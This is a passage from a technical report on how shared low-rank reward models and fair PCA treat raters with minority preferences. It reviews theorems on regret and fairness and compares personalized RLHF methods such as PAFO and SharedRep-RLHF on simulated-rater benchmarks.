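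Their guarantee doesn't cover datasets such as PRISM. It assumes that true rewards lie in the shared subspace and that each earlier rater supplied more comparisons than there are dimensions, so 15 comparisons in 4,096 dimensions are far too few. The reason for requiring diversity still applies, because training reduces only the average error over the raters in the data. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) explains that the diversity condition links this average to the error on a new task. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* bounds the total shortfall over all raters without any assumption about their weights, but a small group could account for most of that total.

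### Kang's theorem

Kang applies this idea to personalized language models. Raters from a fixed set return repeatedly. Each time, the system shows a rater several responses, records their choice, and refits the shared functions and all the weights. Kang measures total regret over all rounds. The regret in each round is the rater's true reward for their best response minus their true reward for the response the model ranks highest.

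The diversity condition here requires raters' weights to span only the directions in which an error could change someone's best response. This is weaker than full coverage, and weights that span all K dimensions always satisfy it.

If the condition holds, even a simple greedy learner, which favours the responses that currently seem best, keeps total regret below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If the condition fails, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds, according to Kang's lower bound. The bound applies to every learner that keeps its probabilities of showing each response within a constant factor of the original language model's. Log T grows slowly, only doubling between 10,000 and 100 million rounds. The bound is compatible with an average regret per round that falls towards zero, so it doesn't by itself imply a permanent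 misfit.

There is also a problem with the lower bound. Regret counts only raters who are already in the population, and an error in the shared functions that leaves all their scores unchanged also leaves their best responses unchanged. The condition can fail only if there is a series of errors that become ever harder to detect from raters' choices but keep changing somebody's top response. Kang's other assumptions appear to rule this out. Every rater's best response must beat the runner-up by a fixed margin, and the set of possible models must be compact, so some of the errors would converge to a model inside the set. That model would give every rater the correct scores but somebody the wrong top response, which is a contradiction. Kang's result for a fixed dataset, where expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, also needs only these assumptions, not diversity.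 The argument for diversity is stronger for newcomers, who may care about something that no earlier rater's choices depended on.

Kang's simulations test only the favourable case, in which the raters' weights span all the necessary directions. The main simulation has ten raters whose weights span all ten shared dimensions. Kang ran it once for 400,000 rounds at each of three settings for how strongly the system favours responses that seem good. Total regret levelled off in all three runs. In one, it reached 37,805 and the last mistake came in round 102,781. In another, it still rose slightly over the second half of the run, from 40,630 to 40,902. In separate tests with fixed datasets and 10, 50 or 100 raters, regret fell roughly exponentially as comparisons were added.

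The theorem's most important assumption is realizability, which excludes off-subspace raters. Even for the raters it covers, a bounded total can be large. One rater with a weight on duty is enough to meet the spanning condition, but the guarantee depends on how much that rater's choices affect the average loss. In the formula for fixed datasets, the exponent contains the square of this effect, so a group one-tenth the size may need about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is consistent with the detection threshold, because Kang's raters keep answering, so the noise in their estimated reward directions shrinks towards zero and even a tiny group eventually becomes detectable.

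### When more functions help

In the example with 1,000 raters, adding a second basis function raises the agreement rate for the group that makes up 10% of raters from 60% to 74%. Part of the error came from having too small a basis, which a higher rank fixes. The rest comes from noise, which can be reduced only with more data or better use of the data.

For the group of 5%, the large-sample theory predicts no gain from adding a second, third or tenth function, because each extra function follows a chance pattern. In a finite sample, each one captures a little of the duty direction by accident, on average one-fiftieth of its squared length, and the first few may capture more. All 50 functions together capture it completely, but then every rater needs 50 weights and the benefit of a shared basis is gone.

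Even unlimited raters can't reveal how two preferences are related if no rater answers questions about both. *High‐dimensional principal component analysis with heterogeneous missingness* gives an example in which every record contains only one of two measurements. For raters, these could be their views on family duty and on privacy. In one population, people who favour duty also favour privacy, and in another they oppose it. If every rater answers questions about only one of the topics, the two populations produce identical data. Two functions can represent both topics, but the data still don't show how to predict a rater's views on privacy from their answers about duty.

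Knowing who belongs to a group can also make its preference detectable. Suppose a developer can identify the 50 raters who care about duty and runs PCA on them alone. Having fewer raters raises the threshold to 2 × √(50/50) = 2, but p is now 1, so p·s² is 6.25. PCA recovers the direction with a squared cosine of 0.68, even though half the group favours duty and half opposes it. Excluding the other 950 raters helps because they contributed only noise about duty. A less precise label can also work. If the 50 are among 250 raters who share a trait, running PCA on those 250 gives a p·s² of 1.25, a threshold of 0.89 and a squared cosine of 0.37.

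## Theory: choosing the subspace so that no group bears most of the error

PCA picks the subspace with the smallest average error, so it can fit most raters well and leave a small group with nearly all the error. A developer who knows each rater's group can instead use fair PCA, proposed by Samadi and colleagues, which picks the subspace that minimizes the largest loss of any group.

### What counts as a group's loss

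A group's error is the average squared length of its members' residuals. Its loss is that error minus the error it would have under the K-dimensional subspace that fits the group best.

The subtraction matters because some groups are hard to fit with any K functions. Suppose group A's members differ equally over ten unrelated things, one of which is length, while group B's members differ only over length. With K = 1, A's error is the same whichever of the ten the function scores. A rule that minimized the larger error could therefore select any of the ten, though nine are useless to B. Fair PCA selects length, which gives both groups a loss of zero.

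With two groups, the solution always gives both the same loss. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* (Shen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose group A's loss were larger than group B's at the solution. Then no small rotation of the subspace could reduce A's loss, because that would also reduce the maximum loss, which the solution already minimizes. In this type of problem, a subspace that no small rotation improves for A is the best one for A, so A's loss would be zero. But B's loss can't be negative, so A's loss can't be larger than B's. With three or more groups, the losses may differ.

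### Relaxation and rounding

Ordinary PCA needs only the eigenvectors of one matrix. Fair PCA has no such formula, and Samadi and colleagues solve it in three steps.

1. They describe a subspace by its projection matrix P, which has K eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Each group's loss is a linear function of P, which makes it easy to work with. The set of projection matrices is the difficult part, because the average of two projections usually isn't a projection.
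2. They relax the problem by letting the eigenvalues take any value from 0 to 1, as long as they add up to at most K. Standard software for semidefinite programming can solve this version. Its answer is at least as good as that of any real subspace, but it may include some directions only partially, for example 0.84 of one and 0.16 of another.
3. They round the answer by keeping its directions and solving again for the eigenvalues alone. With d directions there are d + 1 unknowns, the eigenvalues and the largest loss, so a corner solution satisfies d + 1 constraints exactly. At most three of these concern the two losses and the sum, so at least d − 2 eigenvalues are exactly 0 or 1. At most two are fractional, which leaves K − 1 full directions and two partial ones.

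For two groups, the solution has at most K + 1 dimensions, and its largest group loss is no greater than the best achievable with K dimensions. For k groups, the same counting argument gives at most K + k − 1 dimensions.

*Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2020) improved the bound by letting the directions move during rounding as well. A corner solution can then have f fractional directions only if f(f + 1)/2 is at most k. With two groups (k = 2), at most one direction can be fractional, so no extra dimension is needed. In general, the number of extra dimensions is at most √(2k + 1/4) − 3/2, rounded down.

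| Number of groups | Extra functions, 2018 bound | Extra functions, 2020 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 19 | 4 |
| 75 | 74 | 10 |

If each of PRISM's 75 countries were a group, the last row would apply, and its ten extra functions would more than double a basis of eight.

Tantipongpipat and colleagues also prove that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow, even for K = 1. *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis* (Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues, 2019) avoids extra dimensions by using gradient descent to reduce the total error and the gaps between groups together, but the method may stop at a point that isn't optimal. For two groups, computing time is hardly an obstacle. Shen and colleagues' exact method ran up to eight times faster than the relaxation and took at most 86% longer than ordinary PCA.

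### Equal numbers, unequal losses

Samadi and colleagues found that PCA reconstructed photographs of women's faces worse than men's, even with equal sampling. Each photograph had 1,764 pixels, and in 20 dimensions the gap reached about 10% of the total error. The groups differed much more in loss, which is the error a group would avoid if the subspace were chosen for that group alone. Tantipongpipat and colleagues report that women's loss was 5 to 10 times men's, so most of the men's error would have remained even in a subspace chosen for men. Fair PCA gave both groups a loss between the two, raising men's loss to reduce women's.

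Groups of equal size don't necessarily have equal losses, because PCA also depends on how strongly people vary and whether their variation lies along the same directions. Suppose 50 raters differ only over length, with strength 1.05, and 50 differ only over tone, with strength 1. A single function will score length, and its predictions for the tone raters will be no better than chance. A new sample of raters could easily reverse which group is predicted well. Tantipongpipat and colleagues show the same instability in simulated data, where the group PCA favoured changed from sample to sample, while fair PCA treated both groups alike each time. In the length and tone example, fair PCA would pick an axis about halfway between the two, and its predictions would agree with each group about 75% of the time.

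### The 100 raters again

The calculation below is original to this report. It applies fair PCA to the invented population in which ten of 100 raters care strongly about family duty. With K = 1, the subspace is a single axis, at an angle α from the detail axis towards the duty axis.

- For the ninety, detail alone would be a perfect fit. Their error and their loss are both sin²α.
- For the ten, the best axis is duty, which captures 6.25 of their average squared length. The shared axis captures cos²α + 6.25 sin²α, so their loss is 5.25 cos²α.

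The two groups' losses are equal when sin²α = 0.84, which puts the axis 66° from detail. Each group then has a loss of 0.84. Under ordinary PCA, the group of ninety had a loss of 0 and the group of ten had a loss of 5.25.

The agreement rate rises from about 62% to about 87% for the ten and falls from 100% to about 63% for the ninety. The average over all 100 raters drops from 96% to 65%. Among the ten, the new rate is 99% for the five whose views on duty and detail line up with the axis and 75% for the other five. An axis tilted the same amount the other way has identical losses but swaps the two sets of five, so the method doesn't determine which five get the better fit.

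The ten gain 25 percentage points on average, but each of the ninety loses 37 and ends up about where the ten began. The lower of the two groups' rates has risen by only one point. This is close to what philosophers call levelling down, in which a change makes better-off people worse off without helping anyone, except that here the ten benefit.

The trade-off is poor partly because fair PCA measures loss in squared units of reward, which gives extra weight to the ten raters' strong preferences. This is defensible, because a wrong answer about duty matters more to these ten than a wrong answer about detail does to the others. But fair PCA would also favour a consistent rater over a careless one with the same values, because consistent answers produce a longer fitted direction.

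Tantipongpipat and colleagues compare several other ways to balance groups. Applied to the 100 raters, they give very different results:

| Rule for choosing the axis | Angle from detail | The ten | The ninety | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest average error (ordinary PCA) | 0° | 62% | 100% | 96% |
| Largest minimum captured by a group | 0° | 62% | 100% | 96% |
| Smallest maximum error | 90° | 88% | 50% | 54% |
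| Smallest maximum loss (fair PCA) | 66° | 87% | 63% | 65% |
| Largest product of the amounts captured | 40° | 72% | 78% | 77% |

"Captured" here means the average squared length of a group's projections. The second rule protects the group with the smaller captured amount. That is always the ninety, whose preferences are weaker, so the rule doesn't help the ten. Scaling every rater's direction to length 1 before running fair PCA also puts the axis at about 40°, with 72% for the ten and 78% for the ninety.

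With K = 2 the conflict disappears, because the basis can score both detail and duty, and all 100 raters reach 100%. Fair PCA can also give a better tradeoff when K is larger but still too small to cover every preference. In the earlier population with one large group and ten groups of five, ordinary PCA with eight functions leaves 15 of the 100 raters at 50%, which is no better than chance. Fair PCA can spread the error evenly over all eleven preferences, which gives every rater a rate of about 83% but lowers the average from 93%.

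### Partial fairness

A developer may want to help the worst-fitted group without fully equalizing losses. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, minimize the average error plus λ times the largest loss, where λ sets how much fairness counts. They simulated three groups with weights of 60%, 25% and 15%. With λ = 0.5, 30 dimensions and 550 people, the largest loss fell by 41%, and the method captured about 6% less variance than ordinary PCA.

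They also prove that this method amounts to ordinary PCA with different group weights if the reweighted matrix has a gap between its Kth and next eigenvalues, which it usually does. The example with 100 raters is an exception. PCA switches from the detail axis to the duty axis when the ten raters' weight passes 16%, and at exactly 16% all axes tie, so no choice of weights singles out the axis at 66°. Raising λ also has an abrupt effect, since the axis doesn't change below about 0.07 and jumps straight to 66° above it.

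Xu and colleagues' theory explains the jump. A small λ helps and does little harm if, within the worst-fitted group, preferences along the included directions are correlated with preferences along the omitted ones. The axis can then tilt gradually. The ten raters' views on duty and detail are uncorrelated, so a slight tilt brings the axis closer to some raters and further from the others.

### Noise makes small groups look badly served

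These calculations all use the true reward directions. When the directions are estimated, noise can look like unfairness to a group, because the group's own best subspace also fits the errors in its members' estimates. For example, if nobody had any preferences and the estimates had noise with variance 2 in each of 50 dimensions, as in the earlier example, the variance along a group's own best axis would appear to be about 18 for ten raters and about 6 for ninety, although the true variance of the noise is 2 along every axis. The smaller group would therefore seem to lose more from sharing a subspace, and fair PCA would shift the shared subspace towards that group's noise.

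In Xu and colleagues' simulations, estimation error weakened the method. When they raised the number of dimensions from 30 to 200 with the same 550 people, the method reduced the largest loss by 26% instead of 41%, and it gave up about 11% of captured variance, twice as much as before. Tripling the sample brought the reduction back to 39%. A developer could measure each group's loss on comparisons not used in fitting, but this requires more data from the groups that have the least.

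Centring the data can also erase preferences that raters share, so the averages have to stay in when the data are reward directions. Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila (2025), in *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time*, first subtract each group's average, as is normal in PCA. If all ten raters favoured duty with strength 2.5, this step would remove that shared preference.

### When nobody knows the groups

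Fair PCA needs a group label for every person, and raters who share an unusual preference often have no such label. KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, look for the groups in the data instead. Their max-disparity partition splits the data into two groups so that the difference between the groups' average losses is as large as possible.

There are too many splits to check them all, so the algorithm searches step by step. It starts with two random sets of records as the groups and adds each remaining record to whichever group has the larger loss at that point. It then goes through the records repeatedly, tries moving each to the other group, and keeps the move if the gap widens. The shared subspace stays fixed in this second stage because the two groups together always contain the whole dataset, but each group's own best subspace changes with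 every move.

KM and Jain tested the method on 2,000 student records with 36 features, using nine dimensions. It found two groups, of 1,258 and 742 students, with average losses of 0.06 and 5.46. Daytime or evening attendance and choice of course separated the groups more clearly than gender did, and nationality hardly mattered. An audit by demographic group could have missed this split. Fair PCA then cut the gap in average loss from 5.40 to 0.29.

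The method may not find real groups. In 30 runs from different starting points, the typical overlap (the number of records in both groups divided by the number in either) between two runs' groups was 0.55. Two random groups that each contain 63% of the records, like the larger group here, would overlap by about 0.46. Simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts worse splits to escape dead ends, found a wider gap than the method did on two of the three datasets.

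The algorithm also measures how far a group's projections move when its own subspace replaces the shared one, which differs from the loss KM and Jain define. Suppose K = 1 and a group varies equally along two axes. If the shared subspace is one axis and the group's own PCA picks the other, the group loses nothing by sharing, but the algorithm computes a large loss. This may explain why fair PCA lowered the reported losses for daytime and evening students from 2.20 and 1.06 to 0.13 each without adding dimensions. Under KM and Jain's definition, the two losses could not both have fallen, because ordinary PCA already minimizes the two groups' combined error.

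Applied to raters, the definition also favours tiny groups unless it has a minimum group size. Among the 100 raters, separating the ten from the ninety gives a gap of 5.25, but separating one of the ten from everybody else gives about 6.25, because a single axis always fits one person perfectly. KM and Jain prevent this by requiring at least five records per feature in each group. With 4,096-number embeddings, that would mean 20,480 raters in each group, and PRISM has 1,500 in total. Even in 50 dimensions, the minimum would be 250 raters per group. The search would also pick up people who answer at random, because their estimated directions fit the shared subspace badly too.

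### No use on reward models so far

No published work appears to apply fair PCA or the max-disparity partition to raters' reward functions. The closest is *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which trains a single reward model under constraints that make its behaviour similar across demographic groups, for example by equalizing the groups' rates of correct and incorrect predictions. It doesn't choose a shared subspace for raters with different reward functions.

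Running fair PCA on the fitted reward directions of an existing low-rank model would not be enough. In the form that Eldagla and colleagues use, every fitted direction is V w_u, which lies in the shared subspace, so every residual would be zero, even for a rater whose main concern the basis omits. A developer could first fit a larger basis and then use fair PCA to reduce it, but this would still miss any preference that the larger basis omits.

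The alternative is to define loss by raters' choices. A group's loss would be its logistic loss under the shared basis minus its logistic loss under a basis of the same rank fitted to that group alone. This would limit the influence of very strong preferences, and the developer could check it on held-out comparisons. But with 15 comparisons from each of ten raters, the estimate of the group's own basis would be very unreliable. Methods that give more weight to badly fitted groups during training don't need a separate basis for each group, and researchers have tried them on reward models.

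## Experiments with simulated raters

A simulated rater is a program that chooses between responses using a known reward function. Researchers can't observe a person's true reward direction, so tests on people can only compare a model's predictions with recorded choices. With simulated raters, researchers can set how many have each preference, measure exactly how badly a model fits each rater, and try remedies such as giving small groups more weight.

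### Two simulated populations

For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each from language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten existing reward models scored every response. A simulated rater's score is a weighted average of these ten scores, with random non-negative weights. Later papers call the benchmark Personal-LLM.

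This is the low-rank formula with K = 10 and LoRe's restriction on the weights. Ten shared functions are therefore enough to represent any number of these raters, if the functions can reproduce the ten reward models. One setting controls how evenly the random weights are spread across the reward models. At low values, nearly every rater follows just one of the ten models, and at high values, all raters come close to the same average of them.

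The usual alternative is to give a model a description of a person and ask it to judge as that person would. Zollo and colleagues tried this with 500 descriptions, and the resulting raters mostly agreed. A single response won a majority of their votes on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about half for the weighted averages. They offer the weighted-average raters as a demanding test for personalization methods, and don't claim that these raters closely resemble people.

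The second population comes from *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023). They had ChatGPT answer prompts in the styles of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. Each prompt also has an ordinary answer, making five responses in total. In later experiments with this dataset, called DSP ("domain-specific preference"), each simulated rater always chooses the response in their favourite style.

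Two shared functions are enough to represent five favourite styles if the functions' values can differ by style. If the styles sit at the corners of a regular pentagon and each rater's reward direction points at their favourite corner, that corner scores higher than the other four, so the model predicts every choice correctly. DSP is therefore a good test of what happens to small groups but is poorly suited to testing a basis with too few functions.

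The simulated raters in both populations are perfectly consistent. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would score above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Since none of the simulated raters chooses at random, these experiments can't show whether a model would confuse a rater who chooses randomly with one who has a rare preference.

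### One rater against the majority

Dong and colleagues used eight reward models from Personal-LLM as raters and took a majority vote on every comparison. The most typical rater agreed with the vote 93% of the time. The least typical, user 8, agreed only 33% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random choices.

They then trained several kinds of reward model, most of them by fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-2-7B:

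- The shared model has one reward function for everybody.
- Separate models each learn from one rater's choices alone.
- The personalized model, P-RLHF, is a single network that also receives a learned vector for each rater, so raters share nearly all its parameters.
- GPO (Group Preference Optimization) is a smaller network that receives examples of a rater's past choices and predicts new ones.

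| Model | Accuracy for user 8 | Average accuracy for the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 35% | 77% |
| Separate | 71% | 82% |
| Personalized (P-RLHF) | 57% | 88% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

Sharing parameters, compared with using separate models, lowered accuracy for user 8 by 14 percentage points and raised average accuracy for the other seven users by six. The average over all eight still rose from 81% to 84%, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the model that fits user 8 worse.

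User 8's preferences are largely the reverse of everyone else's. Reversing all of the shared model's predictions would give 65% accuracy for this rater, compared with the personalized model's 57%. A low-rank model with one function and a negative weight could make exactly these reversed predictions. The personalized model is a large neural network that could represent far more complicated differences, so its poor result probably comes from training rather than a lack of capacity.

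GPO's result shows that a model with shared parameters can fit user 8 well. But its accuracy was below 50% for two other raters (46% and 49%), so it moved the errors to different people. Another method, VPL (variational preference learning), summarizes each rater's choices in a hidden variable. Its accuracies match the shared model's to two decimal places for all eight raters. Either the hidden variable had no effect or the VPL row in the table is a copying error.

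Dong and colleagues also tested P-SOUPS, a dataset in which simulated raters hold opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. With 1,000 training comparisons, separate models averaged 74% and the personalized model only 55%. With 10,000, the personalized model led 83% to 79%. When raters contradict each other on most comparisons, a shared network apparently needs a lot of data to distinguish them.

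### Accuracy rises with agreement

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 raters from Personal-LLM, with 20 comparisons each for training and 20 for testing. Each comparison pairs the rater's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. A rater's support rate is the average share of other raters who would make the same choices. *PAFO* defines the minority as the 15 raters with the lowest support rates.

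All three personalized methods examined (P-RLHF, VPL and GPO) were more accurate for raters with more support. For P-RLHF, a rater with 10 percentage points more support had about 5 points higher accuracy on average.

Zhao and colleagues set the random weights so that nearly every rater follows just one of the ten reward models, which gives each reward model about ten followers on average. The minority are therefore mostly raters whose reward model disagrees with the other nine. There may be as many of them as there are followers of a more conventional reward model, so a low support rate in this population doesn't necessarily mean that few raters share a preference.

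DSP separates majority and minority raters more clearly because Zhao and colleagues fixed the size of each group. Of 500 raters, 60% favour the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority consists of three groups of 5% each, who favour the literary, entertainment and ordinary styles.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
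| Shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Regularization | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The shared model's 31.5% on DSP is close to the 25% average expected if it ranked the five styles by popularity, with the three rare ones in some arbitrary order. This is because each test pairs a rater's favourite with one of the other four styles at random, and the highest-ranked rare style would beat two of its four rivals, the next would beat one and the last would beat none. VPL and GPO do little better, although both receive information about the rater.

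GPO scores 34% for the Personal-LLM minority but 81% for Dong and colleagues' user 8. The experiments use different base models and numbers of raters, but the most important difference is the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues' raters supply 20 training comparisons each, while Dong and colleagues train on thousands. Neither figure alone is a reliable guide to how GPO treats unusual raters.

### Specialists and distillation

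PAFO (Pareto Fairness Optimization) tries to improve accuracy for the minority without lowering it for the majority. It starts from P-RLHF and also gives the model some of the rater's past choices as context. Training has three stages:

1. Train one model on everybody's comparisons. Because the majority supplies most of them, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on the minority's comparisons alone. If there are several minority groups, each gets its own specialist.
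3. Start a final model from one of the minority specialists and train it on all comparisons. For each comparison, it learns from both the rater's actual choice and the probability predicted by the specialist for that rater's group.

The third stage is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. If the specialist gives the chosen response a probability of 73%, the distillation part of the loss is smallest when the final model also predicts 73%. Group labels determine which specialist to copy during training, but the finished model works without them.

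Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO raised minority accuracy by 4.7 points on Personal-LLM and 4.8 on DSP, and majority accuracy by 1.8 and 0.3 points. When Zhao and colleagues used the majority's specialist as the teacher for every rater, minority accuracy fell to 71.3% on Personal-LLM and 69.6% on DSP, which erased most of the minority's gain. The choice of specialist therefore seems to matter, although the difference on Personal-LLM is only 11 comparisons out of 300.

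Used alone, the minority specialists reached 86.7% accuracy for minority raters on Personal-LLM and 82.7% on DSP. PAFO therefore recovers only about 30% to 40% of the improvement that specialization offers. The specialists aren't suitable for all raters, because their accuracy for the majority is 74.5% on Personal-LLM and 49.4% on DSP.

A developer who knows each rater's group could keep both specialists and use the right one for each rater. Based on each specialist's accuracy for its own group, this would give an overall average of about 88.9% on Personal-LLM and 79.1% on DSP, slightly above PAFO's 88.7% and 78.1%. Zhao and colleagues reject this option because group membership is usually unknown when people use a model, and because several models need more storage and computation than one. But their tests use the same raters as training, so the raters' groups are known. A new rater would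 have neither a group label nor the learned personal vector that PAFO uses.

### How much PAFO adds to reweighting

Reweighting, a much simpler method, multiplies the loss on each minority comparison by a factor greater than one. On both datasets, it achieved about 64% of PAFO's gain in minority accuracy over P-RLHF.

The remaining difference on Personal-LLM, between 73.3% and 75.0%, is five comparisons out of 300 and could easily be chance. Reweighting also raised majority accuracy on this dataset, from 89.3% to 90.1%. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues' statement that only PAFO substantially improves accuracy for minorities without reducing it for the majority.

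The evidence for PAFO is stronger on DSP. Its lead in minority accuracy is again small, at 1.7 points, but reweighting lowered majority accuracy by 2.0 points and PAFO did not. With 425 majority raters, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison also favors PAFO because Zhao and colleagues tried only factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With a minority of 15%, a factor of 1.3 raises its share of the total weight to just 18.7%. Giving both groups equal weight would take a factor of about 5.7. They also selected the factor that was best for the majority among those that improved fairness.

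In the earlier example with 100 raters, factors up to 1.3 would have no effect, because the single function switches from detail to duty only at a factor of about 1.7. A neural network can respond more gradually, but such small factors are still a weak test of what reweighting can do.

### Worst-off groups and shared functions

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model for each group of raters. Its algorithm alternates between sorting raters into groups and fitting the reward models, then trains one language model to maximize the reward of whichever group currently gets the least. All raters use this same language model, which is a compromise between the groups' preferences.

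They motivate this with a theorem about using a single reward function for all groups. The distance between its coefficients and those of group u is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is the maximum length of an embedding. The bound assumes unlimited data, so it describes the effect of averaging preferences and not the difficulty of learning a rare one. It also changes little among small groups: it rises by 80% when the share falls from 50% to 10%, but by only another 10% when the share falls to 1%.

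Separate reward models avoid this averaging, but a small group has little data to train its own. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, in which a language model continues film reviews from IMDb. The majority prefers positive reviews and the minority prefers concise ones. With MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups' scores were nearly equal only once the minority's share reached about 20%, and the minority's scores fell when its share was smaller.

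SharedRep-RLHF keeps the goal of helping the worst-off group but builds the reward functions from a shared basis. It uses LoRe's formula, with the same restriction on the weights, but for groups instead of individual raters. It learns the shared functions from all comparisons, so the majority's data could improve the minority's reward function if the groups have something in common.

In the main IMDb test, the majority values only conciseness, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% conciseness. A second test uses GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Correctness makes up 20% of both groups' scores there. The other 80% is brevity for the majority and Socratic explanation, which uses guiding questions, for the minority.

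The win rate is the share of prompts on which the method's response scores higher than a reference model's response under the minority's true reward function. The reference model is trained with the true rewards, and a win rate of 50% would mean the method matched it.

| Minority share | IMDb, MaxMin | IMDb, SharedRep | GSM8K, MaxMin | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
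| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The SharedRep-RLHF results are the strongest experimental evidence that sharing a representation can help a small group. On IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF beat MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share tested. At a 1% share, the minority's average score was 0.69 with SharedRep-RLHF and 0.59 with MaxMin-RLHF, while the reference model scored 0.81. On GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF did far better at minority shares up to 10%, but separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%.

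Some of the GSM8K results are odd, because more data about a group shouldn't make its reward function worse. MaxMin-RLHF did much worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep-RLHF's average score for the minority fell from 0.31 at a 1% share to 0.27 at 20%. The published margins of error, 0.002 to 0.004, are far too small to explain these reversals, so they probably leave out variation between training runs.

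The extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) also reports results for the majority. On IMDb, the majority's average score rose at every minority share. With a 1% minority, it rose from 0.45 to 0.69, a larger gain than the minority's own. A bad estimate of the minority's reward can evidently hurt the majority too, because the language model is then trained toward the wrong goal.

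In a third test, on conversations with an AI assistant, the minority cares only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness. The majority has the lower scores here, so the method should protect the majority. With a 1% minority, sharing raised the minority's average score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33.

### The theorem behind SharedRep-RLHF

Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a proof that sharing is better. Their bound on the error in every group's estimated reward direction shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons from all groups together. The bound for separate reward models shrinks like 1/√N_u, where N_u counts only group u's comparisons. For a group with 1% of the data, the second bound is roughly ten times as large.

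The first bound can't be right in general. It implies that enough data from other groups guarantees an accurate reward function for a group that has supplied no comparisons, even though no data determines that group's weights. The proof wrongly treats one group's estimation error as the same for every group's comparisons. The bound by Tripuraneni and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes the error from learning a newcomer's weights from their own comparisons.

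The main theorem builds on this bound. It states that wherever the two methods produce different policies, the shared estimate is better for the group by at least

ρ·ξ − (a term that shrinks as N grows)

Here ρ is the probability of the rarest prompt. For each model the method allows, consider the smallest difference between two responses' scores on the prompt where the model separates the responses most clearly. ξ is the lowest of these differences across all allowed models. One allowed model has coefficients that are all zero, so it gives every response the same score. ξ is therefore zero, and the theorem does not guarantee any advantage.

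Each experiment has two groups and at least two shared functions, so one function can fit the majority and another the minority. Both methods also build on a frozen language model. If training found the best possible fit to the comparisons, it would therefore give the same two reward functions with or without a shared basis. The measured differences must come from the course of training or from chance. The shared layer may pull the minority's function towards the majority's early on, and training may stop before the two separate completely. This would help when the groups have a preference in common and there is little minority data.

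### When sharing helps and when it harms

The results for user 8 and for SharedRep-RLHF involve very different amounts of data, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Sharing across raters reduces noise but leaves out some preferences. As a rater's data grow, the noise matters less than the missing preferences.

The earlier example shows roughly how many comparisons a separately estimated direction needs to match a shared basis. A shared basis that scores only detail agrees with the rater at (1, 2.5) 62% of the time, however precise the weights are. Averaging the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings, as in the calculation of detection thresholds, gives a separate estimate of the rater's direction. This estimate reaches 62% agreement after about 17 comparisons in 50 dimensions and about 1,400 in 4,096 dimensions.

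For a rater whose direction has the same length but lies only 30° from the shared subspace, the shared model agrees with the rater 83% of the time. In 50 dimensions, a separate estimate needs about 320 comparisons to match that rate. Better fitting methods would change these numbers, but sharing should still be most useful to raters who have supplied few comparisons and whose preferences lie close to the shared subspace.

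User 8 has plenty of comparisons and preferences far from the majority's, so a separate model does better. In the SharedRep-RLHF experiments, the minority has few comparisons and some overlap with the majority. The best-performing method on GSM8K changes between shares of 10% and 15%, which also fits this account, but the results are erratic, so this is weak evidence.

Zhao and colleagues combine both approaches by starting their minority specialists from a model trained on everyone and then training them on the minority alone. On Personal-LLM, 15 raters with 20 comparisons each were enough to raise accuracy for the minority from 70% to 87%. Data from other raters can therefore be a useful starting point even for people with unusual preferences, as long as training doesn't hold their model to the majority's pattern.

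### Too few functions or too little data

Most of these experiments can't show what happens when a basis is too small, because the models don't have a small basis.

| Experiment | Preferences among the raters | Limit on shared functions |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, P-RLHF | Eight reward models | No fixed number |
| Zhao and colleagues, Personal-LLM | Mixtures of ten reward models | No fixed number |
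| Zhao and colleagues, DSP | Five styles, which two functions can represent | No fixed number |
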